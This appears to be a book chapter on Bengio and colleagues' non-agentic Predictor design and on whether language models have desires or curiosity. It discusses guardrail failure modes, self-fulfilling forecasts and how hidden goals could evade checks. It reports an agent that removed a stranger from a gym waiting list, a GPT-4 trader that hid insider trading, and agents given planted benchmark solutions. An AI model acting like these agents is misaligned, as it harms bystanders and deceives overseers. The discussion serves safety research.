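A system trained on records of what people said might learn to predict their statements without learning to judge whether those statements are true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the system to include "x is true" among the possible explanations for any record of the form "someone said x".

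Suppose that when Pump 4 loses pressure, a blocked intake is to blame 20% of the time. An inspector writes "blocked" in 90% of the cases where the intake is blocked and in 10% of those where it is clear. Once the inspector has written "blocked", the probability of a blockage is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

Another inspector writes "blocked" every time without looking. That inspector's note leaves the probability at 20%.

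Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to rely heavily on facts like this one, because a single fact can explain what many people wrote in many places. They treat this as an assumption to test by experiment. The assumption seems safest where measurements are plentiful, as with pumps. It is less safe for people's motives, which nobody measures directly, and for old errors that hundreds of authors have copied from one another.

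### The Bayesian target

The calculation about the inspector is a small case of what the Predictor is supposed to do with everything. Its target is the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, and Dₙ is the set of n records. P₀ is the prior, which assigns probabilities to causal models of the world before the system has seen any records, and favours models with short descriptions. Training adjusts the Predictor Q to reduce a loss J(Q), which is zero only if Q gives the same answer as Pₙ to every question.

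Bengio and colleagues call the target honest in the limited sense that its answers depend on the prior and the evidence, not on the answers' effects. An honest answer can still be wrong if the evidence is poor. No computer could calculate Pₙ exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a possible proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each is, and the system averages over several sets of statements.

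### Forecasts that make themselves true

Rewarding a forecaster for being right may seem harmless. But suppose that a bank's customers read a forecast of whether there will be a run on the bank. If the forecast is 10%, they stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is 98%, they panic and the chance is 98%. Each forecast confirms itself, so both are perfectly calibrated. Their expected squared errors are very different, though:

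- for the 10% forecast, 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09
- for the 98% forecast, 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196

Trainers who scored forecasters on what actually happened would therefore favour the one that caused the bank run, even if nobody had asked for a run and the forecaster had started out with no preference about banks. Over many questions, this scoring would tend to select systems that make the world easier to predict, as Bostrom feared.

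Bengio and colleagues respond with consequence-invariant training, which never favours a candidate model because of the effects its answers would have once used. The rule covers the loss, the updates to the network and the choice between saved versions. For example, trainers may not release two versions and keep the one whose forecasts come true more often. They may record what happened after a release, but may use it only as ordinary evidence in a larger dataset for a later training run. Within a training run, the Predictor's answers never affect what it sees next, so on Butlin's view it would be no more an agent than AlexNet.

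The Predictor still has to know that forecasts have effects. It learns to answer questions such as "How likely is a run if we publish 10%?", treating publication as something done to the world. A forecast q passes their consistency test if

q = Q(run | publish q)

Both 10% and 98% pass, and nothing in the Predictor favours either. The scaffold around the Predictor chooses between them by a written rule, such as publishing the forecast with the lower chance of harm. Somebody has still decided that it is better to calm the customers than to alarm them, but because the rule is written down, other people can read it and object.

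Sometimes no forecast is consistent, because people's reactions would make any published number wrong. Suppose drivers stay at home if the forecast chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, which cuts the real chance to 10%. If the forecast is lower, they set out, and the real chance is 80%. The scaffold can then publish the closest forecast available, which is just under 50% and still about 30 points too low.

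Another way to avoid the bank run is a counterfactual oracle, which learns to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Its trainers would have no reason to favour panic, but its forecasts wouldn't show the bank what would happen after an announcement.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Under their definition, the training process must treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, one step at a time, and the published forecast sets the odds. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-confirming. If a Predictor respects the symmetry between left and right, and forecasts a 75% chance of a step to the right when the marker is at 3, it must forecast a 25% chance when the marker is at −3. It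 therefore can't steer the marker to 5 from both places, but it could steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and say it is hard to check from a system's behaviour whether its training met the condition.

### The scaffold and the guardrail

The Predictor only supplies probabilities, so something else has to decide what to do with them. In Lu and Bengio's example, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. It queries the Predictor for the probability that the patch will fix the fault and the probability that it will interrupt an essential service, then compares these probabilities with limits that people set in advance.

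When the scaffold uses the Predictor to veto dangerous outputs, Bengio and colleagues call this a guardrail. The designers first specify a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold computes

increase = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α. Suppose H is the town losing its water supply, which has a 1% chance if the system withholds some advice and a 2% chance if it gives the advice. The increase is −3.89 − (−4.60), or about 0.70. With α set at 0.5, the system stays silent.

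This rule assumes that silence is the cautious choice. If the water supply is already failing, refusing to help may do more harm than a risky suggestion, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis. Small risks can also build up. An answer that raises the log-odds by 0.1 passes easily, but if the increases from fifty such answers add up, a 1% risk becomes 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the whole period of use. They note that keeping each answer below α does not guarantee that the total stays below A_safe.

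The guardrail also depends on someone specifying the right harm. Lu and Bengio recount a news report about a man in Australia who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up a waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling, and removed the person at the front of the queue. A guardrail that checked only for catastrophes would not have blocked this.

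### How rare would dangerous Predictors be?

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so it would fail if the Predictor consistently underestimated one. A network starts with random settings, and it might pass through a dangerous stage before it gets close to the honest target. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, with Pₙ as the judge. Their main theorem limits the chance of getting one:

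P(dangerous at step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell and C_bad are both defined by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands with nearly the same loss J. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when their settings are random, before any training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within any band. If R_shell were at most one in a billion and C_bad at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

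In each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is an average of these fractions, weighted by how likely training is to end in each band, so it has the same upper bound. This bound is easy to prove, but showing that the product is small is hard.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm usually takes many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users by wrongly approving 100 crucial messages to each. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. They offer the number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the illustration strongly favors their argument, because a network's mistakes usually have common causes. For example, a Predictor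 that had learned to treat cheerful users as safe could approve all 10,000 messages because of that one error.

They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for causing H. Training could then favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, if they happened to share some feature that training does reward. A more detailed version of the theorem covers this possibility. It says that the chance of a dangerous Predictor within a band B is at most

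exp(K_B + K_μ + ln N_H − d_B Ψ_B)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| K_B | How well features that affect training, such as the size of the network's updates, happen to pick out dangerous Predictors |
| K_μ | How far the random starting settings favour dangerous Predictors |
| ln N_H | The logarithm of the number of different patterns of mistakes that could lead to H |
| d_B Ψ_B | How rare each pattern is, where d_B is roughly the number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ_B is the rarity that each of these contributes |

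If d_B Ψ_B were 100 and the other three terms added up to 30, the chance would be at most e⁻⁷⁰, or about 4 in 10³¹. If d_B Ψ_B were only 20, the bound would exceed 1 and rule nothing out. Bengio and colleagues admit that Ψ_B could collapse if the harmful mistakes lay in directions that barely affect the loss. Nobody can currently calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Researchers could train many Predictors and search the bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because the search might have missed them.

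Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues say it does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm. It also does not show that the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers, because it measures safety against Pₙ, not the real world. Bengio and colleagues also leave out tampering with the prior or the data, hostile queries, several Predictors working together, and the safety of an agent built around the Predictor.

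### How goals might get back in

A network could acquire a hidden goal even if its training never rewarded one. Being able to plan chess moves helps in predicting a player's next move, so a network that predicts people well probably contains some machinery for planning. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can model a schemer without being one, just as a historian can explain a coup without taking part in it. To do serious harm, a hidden goal would also have to affect many answers in a coordinated way. The scheme would then either show up in the statements that support the Predictor's answers or make those answers depart from Pₙ on a whole set of questions, which would increase the Predictor's loss.

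That reply depends on the claim that coordinated errors are rare, but a single planner inside the network could produce thousands of them as easily as one. Bengio and colleagues grant that a network might also hold beliefs it can't express in words, which would not appear in any explanation. The best point in their favour is that consequence-invariant training gives such a planner no advantage over an equally accurate network without a goal. This makes a hidden goal less likely, but nobody has measured by how much.

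The danger from imitation is easier to see. Gwern thought a dangerous planner inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at playing an agent. Recording who said what should help, because the Predictor never has to continue a speech as if it were the speaker. But Bengio and colleagues also argue that a good Predictor would keep all the information a language model needs. A program could get the probability of each possible next word from the Predictor, pick one, and repeat, which would produce the robot's plea to stay switched on just as a language model does. The design keeps human drives out of the Predictor's own answers, but anyone who can query it freely can imitate those drives with a few lines of code.

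Agency can return through the scaffold just as easily. If a program queries the Predictor for the valve setting most likely to bring the pressure to 6 bar, applies it, reads the gauge and repeats, the program and the Predictor together pursue a target. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and want any agency to be in the scaffold, where the goal is a line that an engineer can read and change. This makes the thin desire easier to find than one spread over billions of numbers in a network. It gives less assurance about the plan, because a short, harmless-looking goal such as "move me up the waiting list" can lead to steps that nobody foresaw.

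### Why agents might win anyway

Gwern argues that people will replace tools with agents whether or not tools are safer, partly for economic reasons. If a person's approval takes up half the time needed for each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. People also get worse at checking as machines improve. In a form of chess where human players could consult computers, the humans at first added a good deal, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes. Finally, users want the result, just as a driver asks for directions only because she wants to get somewhere.

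Gwern's more original argument is that agents will also be better at answering questions, because they can choose their own data and computations. A network can choose which part of a picture to examine closely, how long to spend on a problem and, during training, which examples it would learn most from. A medical trial that checks its results as they come in can often use a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would need. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer and will take other actions only when they help.

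The proof is about the best possible agent. Gwern notes that it assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. Training may not produce such an agent, as Norman found with systems that failed to learn to explore. The proof also doesn't show that people could trust the agent's answers, which matters when they can't check them.

Gwern also uses "action" very broadly. A network that gives more weight to one word than to another makes a choice in some sense, but it isn't aiming at anything outside the calculation. The Predictor could make such choices without wanting anything. Bengio and colleagues would even let the system search databases and run simulations, provided that this only improves the answer to the current question and never trains the Predictor to steer events. If a learned component chooses the searches, its designers must define success as a lower loss, not as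 some effect in the world. So a Predictor could have many of the advantages that Gwern attributes to agents.

The economic argument is harder to answer. A guardrail takes time, and every veto puts a firm at a disadvantage to competitors without guardrails. Lu and Bengio say that AI is already moving from chatbots that answer one step at a time to agents that receive a goal and work out how to reach it. They propose using the Predictor mainly to supervise such agents, which is a more modest role than replacing them but fits the demand for agents.

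### Who asks the next question?

The Predictor has no curiosity. It will estimate the chance that a pump's intake is blocked if someone asks, but it doesn't prefer an informative question to a pointless one. If all the records of Pump 4 come from days when the intake valve was fully open, the Predictor may remain very unsure what happens when the valve is half open. It would report this uncertainty whenever asked, but it would never suggest that someone try the valve half open. Bengio and colleagues' results on accuracy require the data to become more and more informative about how the world works, and the Predictor does nothing to make that happen.

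A person could choose the experiments, as scientists do now, or the scaffold could choose them using the Predictor's probabilities. Suppose the fault is equally likely to be a blocked intake or a worn seal. One test is to run the motor at half speed and see whether the gauge drops. The Predictor gives a 90% chance of a drop if the intake is blocked and a 10% chance if the seal is worn, so the test's expected information gain is about 0.53 bits. Measuring the temperature of the casing would give the same result for either fault, so its expected information gain is zero. A scaffold that ranks tests by expected information gain will run the motor.

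Whether such a scaffold is curious depends on how it ranks the tests. If it values a test only when the result could change the repair, it seeks information as a means, as in Good's theorem. If it always runs the test with the highest information gain, it resembles Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, and the whole system is curious in the narrow sense even though the Predictor wants nothing.

Letting a scaffold choose experiments also affects later Predictors, because the results go into the next dataset. One Predictor's estimates therefore help decide what its successor learns from. Even if each training run is consequence-invariant, the choice of data could drift in some direction over several runs. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody select the data to produce a particular effect, and they think such selection is unlikely to happen by accident. That seems reasonable for records people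 collect for many different purposes, but less so if one program orders most of the experiments.

A scaffold that sought only information would have the same reason as Orseau's agent to close every valve in the town. The guardrail could stop it, provided the designers had listed the loss of the town's water as a harm and the Predictor could already predict that result. An experiment whose effects the Predictor can't predict is harder to judge, and it may also yield the most information.

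## Do present language models want anything?

Bengio and colleagues designed their Predictor to want nothing because they think present language models pick up goals nobody intended. People who disagree about whether these models want anything sometimes have different systems in mind. A text predictor is a network trained only to guess how passages of text continue. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a text predictor that has had further training, in which people or other AI systems rate its answers and developers adjust it to produce more answers like those that score well. The model inside a language agent is usually an assistant.

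Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models have no real goals. He argued that predicting the next word isn't a goal, because a goal has to concern the outside world and a prediction doesn't change what comes next. This seems right about a model that only predicts text, but it is less convincing about a coding agent whose developers reward it for finishing tasks, since what the agent writes determines whether the program works. Sutton also thinks that a system with goals should learn from the results of its actions. A model that lastingly changed its behavior after getting an unexpected result would therefore be evidence against his view.

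### States that work like beliefs and desires

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents have beliefs and desires on almost every leading theory of what these are. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town from 2023. Each resident is a language agent with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and a growing file of memories. The scaffold sends the important memories to a language model, which writes a plan for the next day. One resident's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. This resident met and invited all the others, asked what activities they would like and added their answers to the plan.

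On this account, the resident desires a party because its file contains a sentence to that effect, and that sentence influences what it does. The resident is disposed to act in ways that would bring about a party if its beliefs were true, which many philosophers consider enough for desire. Others ask whether the desire makes sense of the behaviour. It does here, because the resident's conversations that day would have little in common without the party. Jerry Fodor required internal representations that have meaning, cause behaviour and broadly follow everyday psychology. The sentences in the file meet these conditions, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the agent's language of thought is English.

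The residents may lack desires under theories that tie desire to conscious experience, such as the theory that wanting something is being disposed to enjoy it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could act purely out of duty and take no pleasure in it.

Christian List defends a similar view in *Can AI systems have free will?* and defines a desire as a representation of a state of affairs to be achieved, or a ranking of such states. List also says that a mental state controls an action if the system would not act that way without the state, but would still do so with it in other similar circumstances. An experimenter could check this in Smallville by deleting the line about the party, or by giving the same line to a resident of another town.

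If the line passes, the agent as a whole has a desire in the thin sense. But the line is in a file, and a different line would have made the same model plan a funeral instead. The example is therefore little evidence about whether the model itself wants anything.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider more recent coding agents, which divide a job into parts, edit several files, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. They find it natural to say that such an agent wants to meet the user's specification, but they have three doubts: users set the goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and further training may produce only shallow tendencies that a different prompt can override. The doubt about memory seems the weakest, since a person who forgets each day by the next morning can still want lunch. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that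 the question is open.

### Do models have stable preferences?

One way to look for desires in the model itself is to give it many choices and check whether they are consistent with one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models and 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each model was shown two outcomes and had to answer only "A" or "B" to say which it preferred. The researchers asked in both orders, in case a model tended to pick the first option.

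They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible under the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the fraction in brackets is 0, the model should pick each outcome half the time, and if it is 1, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. A good fit means a single ranking explains most of the choices.

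The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would make 25% of them circular. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

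That ranking may be partly due to how the question was asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o ranked countries when its answer scale had no midpoint, but valued all lives equally when it could give a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and the models did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Developers presumably train assistants not to rank nationalities, so a neutral answer could hide a preference, but one as strong as ten to one should show up in other ways too.

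In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models still prefer an option after it improves. For example, a model that would rather a town got a clinic than a library should still choose the clinic if the clinic also treats emergencies. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A set of seven passed only if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

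OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54.1% and 74.3%, and the smallest version, Nano, rose from 25.3% to 58.2%. Reasoning therefore helped more than size did, which doesn't fit well with the idea that coherent values simply emerge as models grow. The test is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, these models' preferences are much less orderly than the low rate of circular choices suggested.

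Even a perfectly consistent ranking might not influence what a model does outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first worked out how seven models ranked different outcomes. These rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had set aside for checking. They then asked each model to write competition entries in the form of essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of three other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

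| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first kind of entry won | Clear effect, out of 28 pairings of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urging the model to do its best or not | 76.8% | 25 |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

The models could do better work, but promising them an outcome they ranked highly did not lead them to do it. They may still have preferences, because a conscientious translator also works equally well whichever charity gets the fee. One sign that outcomes can matter is that when winning would fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no cause. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

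The aversion to harmful causes seems to work as a thin desire, at least in these tasks, because it changes what the models write. The models' ranking of nationalities and animal species has so far affected little beyond the choices researchers use to measure it.

### How hard do models try?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities for a goal that someone gives them. Their measure is

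goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the result the researchers would expect if the model made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and its skill at measuring should allow 17 cm, it scores 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does its best.

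To estimate R_c, the researchers tested each skill separately. In one test, the model could measure a block any number of times, with a random error each time, before stating its height. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built poor towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed well below its ability.

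The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, including one in which a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. Goal-directedness therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait of a model. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Everitt and colleagues also tested only goals given in the prompt. A model that skips measurements may have a competing tendency from its training, such as keeping answers short, much as animals save energy.

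*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail because it lacks an ability rather than a goal. The experimenters therefore changed the agent's surroundings without making the task harder, and the agent coped well. It also handled intermediate goals, though irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. Keeping to a target when the route changes is good evidence of a thin desire, but here too the experimenters set the target.

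### Role play and the chat game

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that an assistant is best understood as playing a character. On their view, the model can continue a conversation as any of a vast number of characters, and it does not itself want what a character wants.

When a model explains what it wanted earlier in a conversation, it may be making up the explanation at that point. Something similar can happen in a guessing game described in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026). A user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only that it has done so, then asks for the number after some other questions. If chance plays no part until that final answer, the model reaches it in exactly the same state in every run, yet it may answer 7 in one run and 3 in another. It therefore cannot have settled on a particular number before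 the user asked.

A person can fail to pick a number and still want to win, so the game does not show that models lack lasting tendencies. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have desires, but they suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or a single aim, such as pleasing the user, may explain why the model behaves so differently with different people. The second reply is easier to test, because it predicts that answers will change with what users want to hear but not with irrelevant changes of wording.

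Preferences that stay the same whichever character the model plays would be evidence against Shanahan's view. Ajayi and colleagues mention studies that link a model's characters to stable patterns inside the network, which is a step toward such evidence. Whether the model is role-playing also matters less once the character has tools, because an agent playing a party planner can send real invitations.

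Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", because he allows them millions of beliefs but only one desire, which is to play the "chat game". The aim of the game is to give replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. Frankish compares a chatbot to a chess computer, which has no need for amusement or company, so the simplest motive that explains its moves is a desire to play chess. A chatbot likewise gains nothing by informing or comforting anyone, and he thinks a desire to play the chat game is enough to predict what it will say.

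*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion based on how developers train chatbots. The training rewards a chatbot for giving answers that paid raters tend to like, and giving such answers is different from wanting the current user to understand something.

Frankish credits people with more desires because their speech is connected with so much else that they do. By that standard, coding agents now provide some evidence against his view of language models, because what they say is also connected with other things they do. If an agent says that a test is failing, opens the file and repairs the fault, a desire to chat doesn't predict the repair very well. His argument about needs still applies, because the agent is no better or worse off when the program works.

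### Does real desire need parts that care?

*Desire homuncularism* develops Dennett's late suggestion that a genuine mind must have parts with simpler forms of caring. It contrasts a company, which still aims at profit after replacing an employee, with a volunteer club, whose aims shift when members join or leave because those aims consist of what the members want. On this view, living things are more like the club. At the lowest level, the parts may be just two physical processes that help each other to last, though each would soon run down alone.

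Goals like the club's are also harder to fake. Someone could satisfy a company's profit motive by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but would have to deceive every member of the club separately. AlphaGo, and perhaps present language models, represent the world in rich detail but have goals more like the company's.

The comparison reasonably supports the idea that some goals are more deeply rooted than others. But the shallower ones may still be desires, since a company can pursue profit for decades while adapting its methods. The proposal is more plausible as an account of thick desire. Its supporters allow that a machine could qualify, so they should change their minds about a language model if its components actively kept themselves going and replacing some of them changed its overall goals. Refuting the general theory would require finding a system that cares but has no caring parts,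 and nobody has an independent test for caring that could identify one.

### Whose goal is it?

Shkolnikov argues that giving a model a goal in a prompt does not make that goal the model's own. A person who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but whoever wrote the script planned the deception. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an illegal tip and hid this from its boss. Shkolnikov points out that the experimenters had supplied the role, the tip and the pressure to make money. He would accept an objective that came from neither the prompt nor the training as evidence against his view.

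This demand is sensible when the question is who thought of a plan, but it is too strict as a test of whether a desire belongs to a system. A desire can come from outside and still be one's own, as with digients like Marco.

Suppose a manager tells an engineer to restore the pressure in Pump 4. The manager chose the goal, but once the engineer accepts it, it determines what she checks and when she stops. Wong similarly argues that machines can act even if their agency depends on the people they act for. If the manager moves her to Pump 5, the engineer drops the old goal at once, just as a language agent does when its user changes the task. A goal can therefore be hers temporarily even though someone else chose it and can replace it.

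The engineer also has desires that explain why she took the job. She wants her wages, she may take pride in her work, and she would refuse to poison the water. A language agent has a trained disposition to do what users ask, within limits. This disposition is a better candidate for the model's own desire than any particular task, because it was there before the task and remains afterwards. Zhou and Ackerman's results fit this description. The models did better work when urged to try harder and worse work for harmful causes, while causes they merely ranked highly had no clear effect.

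### Curiosity as a trained trait

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, includes curiosity among the traits the company wants Claude to have. A trait is not fake just because training produced it, just as a child's curiosity is not fake because a school succeeded in encouraging it.

It is harder to tell whether the training gave the model a tendency to look for answers or only a curious manner, with eager remarks and follow-up questions that raters like. The model would probably describe itself as curious in either case, so its description is weak evidence for either. We would learn more from what it does when a question is open and nobody has asked for the answer.

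### Thin and thick desire in present models

In the thin sense, language agents want things. An agent repairing a program has a target, compares its test results with that target and keeps working until they match. The desire belongs to the model, scaffold and stored task together, and it usually lasts no longer than the task.

Assistants probably have a few thin desires, such as to follow instructions and to avoid helping with certain harms. The evidence for these is better than the evidence that assistants have a general ranking of states of the world. There is little reason to think a text predictor has even these desires, although it can write convincing speeches for characters who want many things.

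None of these studies tests for thick desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that an agent might count as genuinely attracted when it reasons in the normal way from its basic goals, unlike an addict whose drug has distorted that reasoning. Language agents could meet that condition, but the condition seems too weak. The man who turns on every radio he sees could plan carefully how to reach the next one and still find nothing appealing about having it on.

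## Do present language models explore out of curiosity?

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and several colleagues regard language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that lets people use what others have found out. Discovering something new takes a different ability, which young children have but Gopnik and her colleagues thought these models lacked.

### Passing on knowledge and discovering it

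Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, tested this idea on the models of the time. In one problem, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. People associate the lid with a sleeve, but only the pot would work as one. On problems like this, children aged three to seven picked the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. The models were almost as good as people at identifying which objects go together, but much worse at finding a substitute, and tended to choose the lid.

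Another experiment used a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. It may take one block or a combination. Four-year-olds who were free to play with the machine tried out blocks without prompting and worked out which were blickets. When the researchers described the children's trials to several language models, the models struggled to identify the blickets.

These results are out of date, since they concern models such as GPT-3.5 and LaMDA. The blicket comparison is also limited as evidence about exploration, because the children chose their own experiments while the models only read about the results. The models failed at drawing conclusions from those results.

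Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) restated the view more broadly in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argued that people and other animals act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and then come up with new goals. Large models instead summarise and rearrange what people have already written, much as a market price summarises what buyers and sellers know. They allowed that a machine could one day do what people do, but said that all existing systems were very far from it. Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's authors, wrote that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

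This seems largely right about where a model's knowledge comes from. But an agent built around the model might still discover something new, just as someone who learned chemistry entirely from books can still run a new experiment.

### An answer in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues tested whether language agents follow up on things they did not expect to find. They took three standard sets of tasks and planted a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as sending messages through simulated apps, the list of available commands included one described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". In Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line jobs, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix, the researchers put a file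 called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder.

The table shows the range across three models. An agent counts as having used the solution even if it only opened the file or called the command.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 78.6–81.2% | 37.1–50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53.4–98.2% | 5.9–17.4% |
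| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In AppWorld, the notice appeared in 97.54% of its runs, but the model used the command in 0.53%.

With more step-by-step reasoning, the rate at which gpt-oss-120b used the solution rose from 11.1% to 37.1% on Terminal-Bench but stayed close to zero in AppWorld. Giving the model a dedicated file-editing tool cut its rate on SWE-Bench from 17.4% to 11.3% in one scaffold and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. The tool also helped it complete more tasks, so it may have started editing without looking around first.

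Training also affected how often agents used the planted solution. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. When they tested both on AppWorld, the AppWorld-trained version completed more tasks on a single try (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). They also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents respond to surprises, such as removing files partway through a task and then putting them back. None of these made agents use the solution more often.

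Engländer and colleagues checked whether the agents had deliberately avoided the solutions, as they might have if using them looked like cheating. They had a language model, GLM-4.7, read what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 itself wrote as agents in the three turns after finding a solution they never used. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs. The agent's reasoning did not mention the solution at all in half to nearly all of the runs, depending on the model and the tasks.

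This evidence isn't decisive, since training could teach a model to pass over ready-made answers without writing down why. In a better test on Terminal-Bench, the researchers put the solution in a file called "README.md", a name programmers use for ordinary instructions. The agent opened it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as it had used "solution.sh". When it skipped the README, it can hardly have been to avoid cheating, because it didn't know the solution was inside, and the prompt had told it to investigate every file it found. So the idea that the agent was avoiding cheating looks weak for Terminal-Bench, though it remains possible for AppWorld, where the command was openly described as giving the answer.

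Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", by which they mean recognising and investigating relevant but unexpected observations. But an agent doesn't need to be curious to open a file that would finish its job. A permit clerk with no interest in drivers or zones would still read a note headed "answers to today's forms". The agents mostly failed to notice that something mattered, and an agent needs to notice this whether it is curious or merely efficient. When the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b as it came across the file and asked whether anything it had seen might be relevant, its rate rose from 37.1% to 53.3%.

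All the models in this experiment came out in 2025, so it is weaker evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

### Choosing what to learn

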